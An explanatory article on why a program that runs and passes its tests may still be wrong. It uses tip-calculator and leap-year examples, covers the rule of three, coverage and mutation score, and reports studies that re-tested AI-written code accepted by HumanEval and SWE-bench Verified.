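# Running code and passing tests as incomplete evidence that a program is correct

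## What correctness, a specification and a test are

Software testing means running a program on chosen inputs and judging whether the results are acceptable. Programmers also read the code and, for a few critical systems, use mathematical proof. Many people now get their programs from an assistant, an AI system that writes or changes code at a user's request, and cannot read the code. They can still run the program and see whether its tests pass. Running successfully and passing tests are each evidence that a program is correct, but neither is conclusive. The strength of that evidence depends on what "correct" means and what a test can show.

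A program is a list of instructions that a computer carries out, and code is the text of those instructions. An input is anything that goes into the program, such as a typed number, a file or a click. An output is anything that comes out, such as a figure on the screen or a saved record. In a tip calculator, for example, the user enters a bill, a tip percentage and the number of people at the table, and the program shows what each person owes. For a bill of 60 dollars, a tip of 15% and three people, the tip is 9 dollars, the total is 69 dollars and each person owes 23 dollars.

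A program's inputs include more than what the user types. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015), a survey of how testers tell right behaviour from wrong, lists database contents, platform settings and resource limits among the things that act on a program during a test. So the same three numbers may give a different result on another phone, or once the app has stored a year of bills.

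### Correct relative to what

A program is correct or wrong only relative to a specification, which is a statement, written or only intended, of what the program should do on every input it may receive. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1970) used "correct" this way in *Notes on Structured Programming* when he asked whether a multiplying circuit was correct, meaning whether it was "performing according to the specifications".

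Some specifications are only one line long. In a working paper for a NATO conference on software engineering, held in Rome in October 1969, a participant named Feldman specified the square root of a number Z as the X such that X×X=Z. A specification doesn't have to include a method for finding X, and this one doesn't. It also omits a condition Feldman probably wanted, since both 3 and −3 satisfy it when Z = 9.

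Requests to an assistant are far looser. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list of numbers. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, one reader expects 1, 2, 3, 4, while another expects 1, 3, 4, with every copy of the 2 removed. A typical assistant writes code for the first reading without asking, so a user who meant the second gets a working program that does the wrong thing. Lahiri calls the difference between what a user means and what the program does the "intent gap".

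The request "make me a tip calculator" has similar gaps. It doesn't specify whether the tip applies to the tax, how to round uneven shares, or what should appear if someone enters zero people. If seven people split 60 dollars, each owes 8.5714... dollars, so paying 8.57 each leaves the table a cent short and paying 8.58 each overpays by six cents. The user has probably not thought about any of this. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025), a paper on proving such code correct, states that nobody can give a formal guarantee while the user's intention exists "only in their mind".

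Writing the specification down helps, though people get specifications wrong too. Lahiri describes one that GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model, produced for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, and the result to contain no duplicates. Expert reviewers labelled it "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. Only the user can say whether a specification is right, and users often find out late. Oestreicher, another participant at the NATO conference, said that even a very precise specification leads to a finished system that "isn't exactly what is wanted".

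### Tests and oracles

A test is one run of a program on a chosen input, with a rule for deciding whether the result is acceptable. Typing 60, 15 and 3 into the calculator and accepting only 23.00 is a test. A test suite is a program's collection of tests. Programmers usually write tests as code so that a computer can repeat hundreds of them in seconds. Good suites include edge cases, which are unusual or boundary inputs on which programs often fail. For the calculator, these would be zero people, a bill of nothing, a tip of 0%, or "12,50" from someone who writes decimals with a comma.

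Testers call the source of the right answer the test oracle. It may be a person, a formula, a reference program or a written expectation. For the calculator, mental arithmetic is enough. Some oracles need no knowledge of the task, such as the general rule that a crash is nearly always a fault, which Barr and colleagues call an "implicit oracle". The exceptions include systems built to find crashes. When software already exists, the old version can act as the oracle for the new one. Fan, Gokkaya and colleagues (2023) point out in *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* that the old version shows what the system does now, not what it should do, so its mistakes become part of the standard.

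Oracles and the people who rely on them can make two kinds of error. A false acceptance occurs when a wrong program passes the tests or a person approves it. A false rejection occurs when a correct program fails the tests or a person turns it down. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, an essay on training testers, borrows the terms "miss" and "false alarm" from decision theory for nearly the same two errors. A calculator test that accepts only 8.57 for the seven diners would falsely reject a program that rounds up to 8.58, although the user would have been happy with either.

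A false acceptance can happen in two ways. The oracle may accept a wrong answer, for example because the user's own arithmetic is wrong. Or the program may answer every test correctly but fail on an input that no test used. Correcting the arithmetic doesn't help in the second case, which requires tests with different inputs.

Technical writers often use the terms "soundness" and "completeness", but they disagree on which is which. Barr and colleagues call an oracle sound if it accepts only correct behaviour and complete if it accepts all correct behaviour. Lahiri reverses the terms for specifications, calling one sound if it accepts every valid program and complete if it rejects the invalid ones.

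### What a user sees when the program runs

Suppose an assistant has written the calculator with one fault. It ignores the percentage box and always adds 15%.

The user opens the program, and it starts without an error. This rules out faults that stop the computer from launching the code, such as a missing component or, in many languages, a badly formed instruction. It does not show whether any of the results are correct. In some languages it does not even rule out a misspelt name in a line that runs only when somebody enters, say, zero people.

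Next the user enters 60 dollars, 20% and three people, and reads 23. The right answer is 24, but 23 is plausible as one person's share of a restaurant bill. It also rules out more obvious failures, such as a blank screen, a negative number or 2,300 dollars. The user's sense of the likely range is an oracle of a sort, but it is far too coarse to catch a one-dollar error.

A more careful user works out one case by hand, with a 15% tip, gets 23 and sees 23 on the screen. This rules out every program that gets this input wrong, including many broken calculators, but not the faulty calculator in this example, which gets it right.

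A test suite rules out every program that fails on any of its inputs, as long as its oracles judge the results correctly. If a suite has ten tests that all use a 15% tip, the faulty calculator passes them all, but a single test at 20% catches it. What a suite rules out therefore depends on which inputs it contains as well as how many. The confidence that a given number of passes justifies can be calculated. A suite that checks only results also doesn't show whether the program has vulnerabilities that an outsider could exploit.

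The weaker observations, that a program starts and that its output looks sensible, call for more care when an assistant wrote the code. Lahiri calls such code "plausible by construction": it looks right, compiles (the computer accepts it as well-formed), and often passes a few tests. If an assistant's wrong programs nearly always start and give sensible-looking output, these observations do little to distinguish them from correct ones.

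### When nobody knows the right answer

A tip is easy to check, but for other programs no one knows the answer in advance, often because the program was written to find it. Elaine Weyuker, an American computer scientist, discussed such "non-testable" programs in 1982. Testers use the term "oracle problem" for the general difficulty of telling right behaviour from wrong on a given input.

Barr and colleagues define an ideal oracle, the "ground truth", which always gives the right answer, but say it is unattainable in all but the most trivial cases. They found 694 publications on oracles and related topics from 1978 to 2012. Only 56 dealt with what to do when no automated oracle exists, although Barr and colleagues describe most industrial testing at the time as lacking one, with a person checking the results by hand.

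So the last resort is a person who knows roughly what to expect. Barr and colleagues report that people take longer to check a program on arbitrary, machine-made inputs than on recognisable ones, and that in one set of case studies testers judged readable text faster and more accurately. This is a problem because strange inputs are good at exposing certain kinds of fault.

The difficulty is also greater for some users than for others. A teacher who asks for an app to record which pupils have paid for a trip can compare the screen with a list on paper. Someone who asks for a program to project a pension over thirty years, or to analyse a survey, may have no independent answer to compare the output with. Simple cases with known answers, such as a pension with no growth or a survey with one respondent, are still worth trying, but they leave the result the user wants unchecked.

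### Testing and the absence of bugs

A bug is a fault in a program. The best-known sentence about testing comes from Dijkstra's *Notes on Structured Programming*, dated August 1969. He wrote that testing a program can serve "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". The record of the NATO conference in Rome has a shorter version: "Testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs."

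Dijkstra's argument concerns the multiplying circuit in a computer at his university. The circuit took two whole numbers of 27 bits each (a bit is a single 0 or 1), so testing every pair would require 2^54 multiplications, about 18 quadrillion. Dijkstra estimated that this would take more than 10,000 years at some tens of microseconds each. A processor that did a billion multiplications a second would finish in about seven months, but computers now routinely multiply 64-bit numbers, and testing all 2^128 pairs at that speed would take around 10^22 years.

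The circuit would perform almost none of the possible multiplications in its working life. Its owner still needs all of them to be right, because nobody knows beforehand which ones will come up. Anyone who treats the circuit as a black box, looking only at its inputs and outputs, can test only a sample and may miss whole classes of critical cases. Dijkstra proposed reasoning from the circuit's internal structure instead.

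Alan Perlis, an American computer scientist, disagreed in Rome. He held that much program complexity is spurious and that a number of properly chosen test cases would be enough to test a program fully. On his view, the hard part is finding the right cases. His view fits the calculator, where one test at 20% was enough, but whoever chose that test had to suspect the percentage box.

The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* also points out exceptions to the sentence. If there are few possible inputs, one can try them all. A form that takes only a month and a day has 372 combinations, and a person could check every one against a calendar. Tests also show the absence of bugs on the inputs they cover. This matters for small personal tools, because Dijkstra's premise that nobody knows which inputs will come up may not hold for them. Somebody who always tips 15% could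 use the faulty calculator for years without harm, but a friend who borrows it might enter a different percentage and get a wrong answer. Reynolds, also at the NATO conference, observed that obscure bugs become more likely to appear with time and with wider use.

### Vibe coding and the check that remains

Vibe coding means making software by describing it to an AI assistant and judging the result mostly by running it. Andrej Karpathy, an experienced programmer, coined the term in a February 2025 post. *Vibe Coding* (2026), an entry on Martin Fowler's website, quotes the post at length. Karpathy accepted every change without reading it and pasted error messages back without comment. "I just see stuff, say stuff, run stuff, and copy paste stuff", he wrote, and he thought this was not too bad for throwaway weekend projects. The entry distinguishes vibe coding from agentic programming, in which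 programmers let the assistant write all the code but review it and care about its structure. Many people use "vibe coding" for both.

Karpathy chose not to look at the code, but many other people have no choice. *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026) describes a non-programmer who built an app for managing school trips, entirely in Romanian. She wrote a specification, had Google's tool produce the app, tested it and got its bugs corrected. The tool made significant mistakes, but she ended up with the app she needed. One success does not show how often the method works, but it does show that someone without programming skills can state what a program should do, try it, and report what went wrong.

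A user who cannot read code faces every program as Dijkstra's black box, and can check it directly only by running it. The alternative is to ask a programmer or another assistant and trust their judgement. The danger is that the user takes a successful run as proof that the program is correct. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025), a review of writing about the practice outside academic journals, lists this habit as "Run-and-See Validation". *From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) includes the habit in its definition of vibe coding, in which users evaluate the output mainly by running it and, when something breaks, prompt again instead of debugging systematically.

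Researchers who compare assistants also judge programs mostly by running them. A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming problems, each with its own tests, and the pass rate is the share of problems for which an AI system's program passes the tests. In 2023, GPT-4 had a pass rate of 67% on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 problems, according to figures that Fan and colleagues collected. As a measure of how many programs were correct, that figure is too high if the tests passed wrong programs and too low if they failed correct ones.

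## How much a passed test tells you

A passed test is evidence that a program is correct only to the extent that an incorrect program would have failed it. The strength of the evidence from a test suite therefore depends on how many inputs the program accepts, which of them the tests used, and how the tester chose them.

Suppose a user asks an assistant for a function that takes a year and returns whether it is a leap year. The specification is the modern calendar's rule that a year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that a century year must also be divisible by 400. The assistant's function checks only whether the year is divisible by 4. The user tries 2020, 2023 and 2024, and all three answers are correct. But the function would return yes for 1900 and 2100, which are not leap years.

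### From some inputs to all inputs

A 32-bit integer can take 2^32 values, about 4.3 billion, so a function that takes two of them has 2^64 possible inputs, about 18 quintillion. A computer running a billion tests a second would need about 585 years to try them all. A text box that accepts twenty lower-case letters has about 2 × 10^28 possible entries, which would take some 630 billion years to test at the same speed. Most apps also respond to stored data and to the order of the user's clicks, which multiplies the possibilities again. Nearly every test suite therefore covers a tiny sample of the possible inputs, and anyone who relies on it is drawing a conclusion about inputs that nobody tried.

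People draw such conclusions about physical things all the time, for example that a bridge that has carried forty tonnes will carry thirty. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why this reasoning fails for software. A small change of input can produce an entirely different output, and failures come from specific, non-obvious combinations of events, with no identifiable stress building up beforehand. The leap-year function is right for 1896, 1899, 1901 and 1904, and wrong for 1900. Correct answers on either side of an untested input are therefore weak evidence about that input. The conclusion needs other support, which could come mainly from choosing test inputs at random or from knowing where programs of this kind go wrong.

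### Testing random years

A leap-year function that checks only whether the year is divisible by 4 is wrong on three years in any 400 consecutive years, such as 2100, 2200 and 2300. Its failure rate on random years is therefore 3/400, or 0.75%. Even if a tester checks every answer correctly, the function has a 0.9925^100, or about 47%, chance of passing 100 random tests. The tester would need about 398 random years for a 95% chance of catching the error. A tester who knows that century years are leap years only when divisible by 400 can catch it by testing 1900 alone.

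The same arithmetic shows how much a pass should change the user's mind. Suppose the user initially thinks the function is equally likely to be correct or to check only for divisibility by 4. The tests on 2020, 2023 and 2024 don't change those odds, because both versions pass them. Passing 100 random tests raises the probability that the function is correct from 50% to 68%, and passing 398 raises it to 95%. A single pass on 1900 rules out the divisible-by-4 version.

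### The rule of three

Real users don't know which faults are possible or how often each would show up. They can still put a limit on the overall failure rate. If a program fails on a share p of inputs, it passes n independent random tests with probability (1 − p)^n. The tester asks how large p could be before an unbroken run of n passes became a surprise, meaning something that happens less than 5% of the time. That limit comes from the equation

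(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is close to 3/n. Statisticians call this the "rule of three". After n random passes and no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. The approximation is good when n is above about 30. For smaller n, the tester should solve the equation exactly, as in the table for n = 3 and n = 10.

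| Random passes in a row | Failure rates ruled out at 95% confidence | Chance that the faulty leap-year function passes them all |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | above 63% | 98% |
| 10 | above 26% | 93% |
| 100 | above 3% | 47% |
| 398 | above 0.75% | 5% |
| 1,000 | above 0.3% | 0.05% |

A hundred clean random tests are compatible with a failure rate of up to 3%, or thirty failures a day if people use the program a thousand times a day.

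Higher confidence requires more tests. At 99%, the 3 becomes 4.6. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a system that handles 4,602 demands without failing, which supports 99% confidence that its failure rate is below 1 in 1,000.

### Where the rule stops applying

Bishop and colleagues attach two conditions to that figure. The oracle must be perfect, reporting a failure if and only if there is one, and the tester must pick each input with the same probability that it has in real use. The derivation also assumes that the inputs are drawn independently and the program stays unchanged.

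A user who believes that every fourth year is a leap year fails the oracle condition, because they could test 1900, see "yes", and accept the wrong answer.

The condition about real use is harder to meet, partly because real use differs from person to person, as with the borrowed tip calculator. The figure of 3 in 400 assumes that every year is equally likely to come up. In an app that stores the birthdays of people born since 1901, the faulty function will make no mistakes until 2100. Littlewood and Strigini note that, in general, a program has a reliability only in a particular environment. In 1993 they knew of no way to predict its reliability in one environment from tests in another.

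Hand-picked demonstrations violate both the sampling and independence conditions. The user chose 2020, 2023 and 2024 because they were familiar and the answers were easy to check, but such years are unlikely to expose a fault in handling century years. Adding 2016, 2019 and 2021 would double the number of passes but add almost no evidence. A demonstration prepared by the program's maker can be worse, since the maker may have chosen inputs that already worked. In all these cases, 3/n is no longer a valid upper bound on the failure rate.

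The assumption that the program hasn't changed is especially hard to rely on when an assistant edits the code. A user who asks for a new colour scheme may get back a program in which other parts have changed too, and a hundred tests passed before the request are evidence only about the earlier version. Littlewood and Strigini discuss the same problem for fixes. A bad fix can make a program worse by any amount, and the only way they see to regain confidence is to run the software for a long time without a failure from the fix. Rerunning the old inputs is worthwhile, but the formula requires fresh ones, because the assistant may have repaired the program only for the inputs that had failed.

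Engineers do sometimes meet the conditions. Bishop and colleagues describe the software that helps protect Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor. It was originally required to fail in at most 1 of 10,000 demands, but the industry's experts could not agree that the evidence supported that figure. Regulators accepted 1 in 1,000 after a review of the whole plant, which has a simpler hardware system as a second line of protection. Later, extensive tests that were statistically representative of real operation supported the weaker figure with high confidence. By the formula above, supporting the stronger figure would have taken ten times as many tests.

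### Failure rates too low to test

Testing also improves a program less as the program becomes more reliable. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a command and control system whose developers fixed faults as testing revealed them. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total running time in testing grew nearly twelvefold, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The frequent faults show up early and get fixed, leaving the rare ones. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

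Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, applied this kind of arithmetic to life-critical software. Their target is a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission, the sort of requirement that applies to aircraft controls. A system that just meets this target runs for about ten billion hours on average before it fails. Testing one copy until it failed would take about 1.14 million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years. Even then the tester would have seen only one failure, too few for a reliable estimate.

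Butler and Finelli also examined two ways around the problem. The first is to keep removing bugs and extrapolate the fall in the failure rate. In an earlier experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first bug was removed and on 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend held, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. The second is to run several separately written versions and take a vote on their outputs. The calculation assumes that the versions fail independently, and they argue that no feasible experiment could establish this at such low failure rates. Knight and Leveson tested the assumption at much higher failure rates by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and found that the versions failed together far more often than independence predicts.

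Slow systems are an exception, because the number of inputs matters more than the hours of testing. If a system receives one input a month and a tester can check each input in a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would meet the same target. Butler and Finelli warn that this is optimistic, since slower systems usually take longer to process each input and somebody has to judge each answer.

A tip calculator doesn't need one-in-a-billion reliability, but a personal app can have a rare fault with serious consequences, such as erasing the saved records once in 100,000 uses. Ruling out that fault at 95% confidence would take about 300,000 random tests, all of them passing.

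### Coverage

Since counting passes is so expensive, programmers also score the suite itself. The most common score is coverage, the share of a program's lines or branches that the suite executes. The faulty function is short enough to show how it works:

```
def is_leap(year):
    if year % 4 == 0:
        return True
    return False
```

The first line names the function. The second checks whether dividing the year by 4 leaves a remainder of 0. If it does, the function returns True, for a leap year. Otherwise, the last line returns False. Not counting the first line, the function has three statements and two branches, one for each result of the check.

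A test on 2024 runs the condition and "return True", which covers two of the three statements and one of the two branches. A second test on 2023 runs "return False" and raises both coverage scores to 100%. The function still returns True for 1900, which was not a leap year.

Here is a correct version:

```
def is_leap(year):
    if year % 400 == 0:
        return True
    if year % 100 == 0:
        return False
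    if year % 4 == 0:
        return True
    return False
```

On the correct version, the user's three years, 2020, 2023 and 2024, execute five of the seven statements, or 71%, and never reach the answers for century years. The same tests score 100% on the wrong program because coverage measures how much of the existing code they executed, and that program's fault is missing code. The lower score on the correct version is useful because it shows the tester that the century years are untested.

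Coverage also ignores the oracle. A suite that runs every line and accepts whatever comes out gets full marks.

### Mutation score

Mutation score, the share of deliberately planted faults that a test suite detects, comes closer to what a tester wants to know. A tool makes many copies of the program, each with one small change, and runs the suite on every copy, called a mutant. A mutant counts as caught if at least one test gives a different result on it than on the original program.

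Five mutants of the faulty function, tested on 2020, 2023 and 2024, come out like this:

| Change to the function | Result |
|---|---|
| Divides by 5 instead of 4 | Caught at 2024 |
| Divides by 2 instead of 4 | Missed |
| Asks whether the remainder is not 0 | Caught at 2020 |
| Returns False for years divisible by 4 | Caught at 2020 |
| Returns True for all other years | Caught at 2023 |

The tests catch four of the five mutants, a score of 80%. The missed mutant treats every even year as a leap year, and none of the three tests used an even year that is not divisible by 4. Adding a test for 2022 catches it and raises the score to 100%. Mutation testing found a gap in the suite that coverage missed.

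Some mutants are impossible to catch. If the tool changes "remainder is 0" to "remainder is 0 or less", the function behaves as before, because the remainder is never below zero. Programmers call this an equivalent mutant and leave it out of the score. A person often has to decide which mutants are equivalent, which makes mutation testing slow on large programs.

Even if the tests score 100%, the function is still wrong about 1900, because every mutant starts from the faulty original. Mutation testing finds this gap only when the century rule is already in the code. One mutant of the correct version returns True instead of False for century years, which makes it the same as the assistant's faulty function. The tests on 2020, 2023, 2024 and even 2022 all miss that mutant, which would lead a tester to try 1900.

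### How well the scores predict faults found

Before assistants wrote much code, researchers disagreed about how well these scores predict the faults a suite will find. In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) made 31,000 suites for five Java programs of up to 724,000 lines by drawing at random from the developers' own tests. They compared each suite's coverage with the share of planted faults it caught. Across suites of all sizes, the two mostly rose together, with a rank correlation (1 means identical ordering, 0 means no relation) of 0.80 to 0.85 for Joda Time, a date-handling library. Among suites of the same size, the correlation for Joda Time fell to about zero, though for another program it stayed between 0.46 and 0.85. Much of coverage's apparent value came from high-coverage suites containing more tests. Inozemtseva and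 Holmes concluded that coverage is useful for finding under-tested parts of a program but is a poor target, and suggested mutation score as a possible replacement.

Holmes later co-wrote a paper that disputes part of this method. *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020) argues that researchers should not hold suite size fixed, because better suites naturally have more tests. It reviews four well-known studies, two on coverage and two on mutation score. In each pair, one study found a strong link with fault detection and the other found a weak one after controlling for size. In the paper's own data on 231 real faults, suites with higher scores found more faults and were also larger. This is consistent with the modest view that raising coverage or mutation score usually helps, partly because it makes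 people write more tests.

In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (September 2026), Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues asked whether any of this carries over when AI models write both the code and the tests. Five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote 233,300 Python programs for the problems in four benchmarks. Half of the requests used deliberately vague or faulty task descriptions. Comparison with reference solutions showed that 73,785 of the programs were wrong, and most of these were easy to expose. The median wrong program gave a wrong result on about a third of the tests, so ten independent tests with correct expected answers would miss it less than 2% of the time.

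In their main experiment, Hamidi and colleagues kept only faults that fewer than a quarter of the tests exposed, and only the hardest one for each task and model, which left 6,066. They then generated tests with an AI model and built suites that scored as high as the whole pool of tests on statement coverage, branch coverage or mutation score. These suites triggered 33%, 39% and 32% of the faults respectively, meaning that at least one test input made the faulty program behave differently from the reference. They detected only 1% to 2% of the faults, because for nearly all the triggered faults, the tests accepted the wrong answer. For the leap-year function, such a test would run 1900 and expect "True", because the model took the expected answer from the faulty code.

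When Hamidi and colleagues hid the code and had a model write the expected answers from the task description, suites chosen by mutation score detected more faults, in the best case 28.6% instead of 1%. Detection did not change for suites chosen by coverage. Even then, the suites caught at most about 30% of the faults. These faults were selected for being hard to find and came from short Python functions written by lighter or older models, so that figure is not the share of all AI-written bugs that tests catch. A more general result is that picking tests by coverage or mutation score was little better than picking the same number at random.

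*Who Verifies the Builder?* (October 2026), a paper on checking software that AI agents produce, still calls mutation analysis a stronger criterion than coverage. The results of Hamidi and colleagues give that ranking little support for AI-written code. Either way, a user whose assistant reports "100% coverage, all tests passing" learns that the tests executed every line, but not whether the expected answers are right. If there are only a handful of tests, a person who can't read code may be able to check those answers against a calendar or a calculator.

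### When passing is strong evidence

The leap-year function, like the form that takes only a month and a day, has few enough inputs to test completely. A computer can compare its answers for all 9,999 years from 1 to 9999 with those of a trusted calendar program in well under a second. Passing every test is close to proof, provided the result depends only on the year and the calendar program doesn't make the same mistakes. Bishop and colleagues, writing about safety-critical systems, consider cases like these very rare. Such cases are more common among small personal tools, and a user can sometimes create one by asking for fewer options. If the app offers a menu of years from 1900 to 2100 instead of a box to type in, there are only 201 inputs to check.

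When there are too many inputs to test them all, the best substitute is a broad suite aimed at the places where programs of that kind tend to fail. The leap-year rule divides the years into four groups: those divisible by 400, the other century years, the other years divisible by 4, and the rest. Testing 2000, 1900, 2024 and 2023 covers each group once. A tester who half remembers that century years are a special case might test only 2000, which the faulty function handles correctly.

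One test per group is enough only if the program treats every year in a group alike. The mutant that accepted all even years does not, because it correctly rejects 2023 but wrongly accepts 2022, which is in the same group. A careful tester therefore adds a few more years within each group, and then perhaps a hundred at random to catch mistakes nobody thought of. If everything passes, the chosen years have ruled out the mistakes they were meant to catch, and the random ones suggest that any remaining failure rate is at most about 3%. A rarer fault can still get through. A function that looked years up in a stored list with one wrong entry in every 400 would pass all hundred random tests about 78% of the time.

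## What stronger tests found in code that had already passed

A test suite cannot reveal its own false acceptances, so researchers add tests to find them. They collect programs that passed a benchmark's tests, run them on an extended version of the suite, called an augmented test suite, and count how many now fail. A new failure may be caused by an error in the program or in an added test, so the accuracy of the count depends on how carefully the failures are checked.

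### HumanEval with eighty times as many tests

In 2023, researchers widely used HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python problems with a median of only seven tests per problem. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) introduced EvalPlus, a tool that adds more tests.

One example from Liu and colleagues shows what the original tests missed. The task is to return the elements that two lists share, sorted and without repeats. ChatGPT's program sorted the shared elements but then converted the result to a set, a Python structure that removes repeats and doesn't keep order. It still returned 2, 3, 4 for the lists 4, 3, 2, 8 and 3, 2, 4, because standard Python stores the members of a small set in eight numbered slots, and whole numbers from 0 to 7 normally go into the slot with their own number. The number 8 goes into slot 0, so when both lists are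 6, 8, 1, the program returns 8, 1, 6 instead of 1, 6, 8. The original test inputs that Liu and colleagues reproduce include an 8 several times, but never in both lists.

EvalPlus first shows ChatGPT a problem's reference program and some existing tests and asks for difficult inputs, about 30 per problem. It then makes up to 1,000 more by altering those inputs according to their type. It raises or lowers a number by one, drops or repeats an item in a list, or cuts a piece out of a text. EvalPlus calls this mutation, but it changes the inputs, whereas a mutation score is based on faults planted in the program. For 83 problems, Liu and colleagues also wrote conditions that a valid input must meet, such as "n is above 0", so that no program fails on an input the task never covered. The expected answer is whatever the reference program returns. The resulting test set, HumanEval+, has an average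 of 764.1 tests per problem, up from 9.6.

Nearly all of the 26 models tested scored lower on HumanEval+ than on HumanEval. The problem counts below are calculated from the published percentages for three of the models, each of which gave one answer per problem. In the last two columns, the HumanEval+ pass/fail results are assumed to be correct.

| Model | Passed the original tests | Passed HumanEval+ | Share of accepted programs that were wrong | Share of wrong programs that the original tests caught |
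|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 145 (88.4%) | 125 (76.2%) | 14% | 49% |
| ChatGPT | 120 (73.2%) | 104 (63.4%) | 13% | 73% |
| StarCoder | 56 (34.1%) | 48 (29.3%) | 14% | 93% |

For all three models, about one in seven programs that passed the original tests was wrong, although the models' abilities differed greatly. Those tests caught nearly all the wrong programs from StarCoder, a weaker model, but only half of GPT-4's. Passing them raised the chance that a program was correct from 29% to 86% for StarCoder, but only from 76% to 86% for GPT-4. A few simple tests are good at catching crude mistakes, which better models make less often.

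The augmented suite also changed some rankings. Two openly available models, WizardCoder-CodeLlama and Phind-CodeLlama, did no better than ChatGPT on the original tests, but on HumanEval+ they passed 106 and 110 problems, compared with ChatGPT's 104. WizardCoder's two-problem lead was small, and it disappeared when Liu and colleagues averaged over many randomly varied answers, where ChatGPT scored 62.5% and WizardCoder 54.5%.

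#### Mistakes in the answer key

Because the benchmark's expected answers come from its 164 reference programs, Liu and colleagues rewrote and tested those programs. They found defects in 18 of the originals. Ten had faulty logic, five failed on edge cases such as an empty list, and three were too slow.

One of the ten was supposed to check whether a date is valid, but it rejected 31 December 1999. Its author wanted to reject a day above 30 in April, June, September and November, and wrote roughly this:

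```
if month in [4, 6, 9, 11] and day < 1 or day > 30:
    return False
```

Python groups "and" before "or", so this line rejects any day above 30 in any month. Putting brackets around the two conditions on the day fixes it. None of the original tests exposed the mistake. If Liu and colleagues had generated hundreds of new tests from the uncorrected program, correct date checkers would have failed any test with a valid date on the 31st.

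#### Sixteen well-chosen tests

Running 764 tests per problem takes a long time, so Liu and colleagues looked for a smaller suite with the same effect. They kept the original tests and added only enough new ones to meet a given goal. The closer GPT-4's score on the smaller suite is to 76.2%, the better that goal worked.

| Goal for the smaller suite | Tests per problem | GPT-4's pass rate |
|---|---|---|
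| Original tests only | 9.6 | 88.4% |
| Run the same branches as the full suite | 11.3 | 86.0% |
| Catch the same planted faults | 11.4 | 82.9% |
| Catch the same wrong programs from other models | 13.8 | 78.7% |
| All three goals together | 16.1 | 78.0% |

Coverage was again a weak guide to which tests were useful. The most useful were those that had already caught wrong programs from other models. But choosing the 16 tests for each short suite required first running the hundreds in the long one.

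### How SWE-bench grades a patch

Each HumanEval program is a single short function, but much programming work changes existing software. SWE-bench measures this kind of work with 2,294 tasks from 12 well-maintained Python projects. In each task, an assistant reads an issue (a written problem report or change request) and the project's code from before the issue was resolved, then proposes a patch.

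The tests come from the original human fix. A programmer submits a fix to such a project as a pull request, which usually adds or changes some tests too. SWE-bench adds those tests and the assistant's patch to the old version of the project, then runs the test files that the pull request changed. At least one test must go from failing to passing, as evidence that the patch solves the issue. Any of these tests that passed before must still pass, as evidence that the patch broke nothing. The assistant doesn't see the tests while it works.

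In 2024 OpenAI hired 93 developers to screen out tasks with vague issues or tests that demanded too much. The 500 remaining tasks form SWE-bench Verified.

The programmer who wrote a task's tests wanted to check one patch, but the benchmark uses those tests to judge whether patches the programmer never saw are correct.

### Comparing accepted patches with the human fix

In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) examined all 877 patches from CodeStory, Learn-by-interact and OpenHands that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified. The three assistants had pass rates between 53% and 62%.

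Their easiest check needed no new tests. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the human fix changed, so they also ran each project's other tests, except those that checked coding style or gave inconsistent results. Sixty-eight of the 877 patches (7.8%) failed a test that the human fix passes. One patch changed how Django, a toolkit for building websites, encodes visitors' session data. It passed the tests for its issue, but Django's existing decoding function could no longer read the data.

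The researchers next gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, each accepted patch together with the human fix, and asked for a test that one would pass and the other fail. They ran each test 20 times on both versions to remove unreliable ones. They found a difference in behaviour for 260 patches, or 29.6%.

A patch may differ from the human fix and still be right, so Wang and colleagues read a sample of 77 of the 260 patches. They judged 22 certainly wrong and 4 certainly correct. They could not decide about the other 51 because it was unclear from each issue which behaviour its author wanted.

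Half of the 22 wrong patches fixed the issue but broke something else. One was for SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. With automatic evaluation switched off, SymPy wrongly rejected ordinary points for having "imaginary coordinates". The assistant's patch skipped the check for imaginary coordinates whenever evaluation was off, so SymPy accepted ordinary points but also accepted points that did have imaginary coordinates. The human fix corrected the check.

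In one undecided case, Matplotlib, a library for drawing charts, crashed when a program tried to save certain figures to disk. The assistant's patch and the human fix both stop the crash. When a program loads the figure again, the human fix leaves its drawing surface accessible, while the assistant's patch leaves it empty. The issue doesn't specify what should happen to the drawing surface.

Wang and colleagues applied the 28.6% rate of definite errors to all 260 differing patches and added the 23 that had failed only the projects' own tests. They estimated that 11.0% of the accepted patches were wrong, which would mean that the three assistants' scores were about six points too high. If every undecided patch were also wrong, the estimated share of wrong patches would be about 31%.

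### UTBoost adds tests to the benchmark

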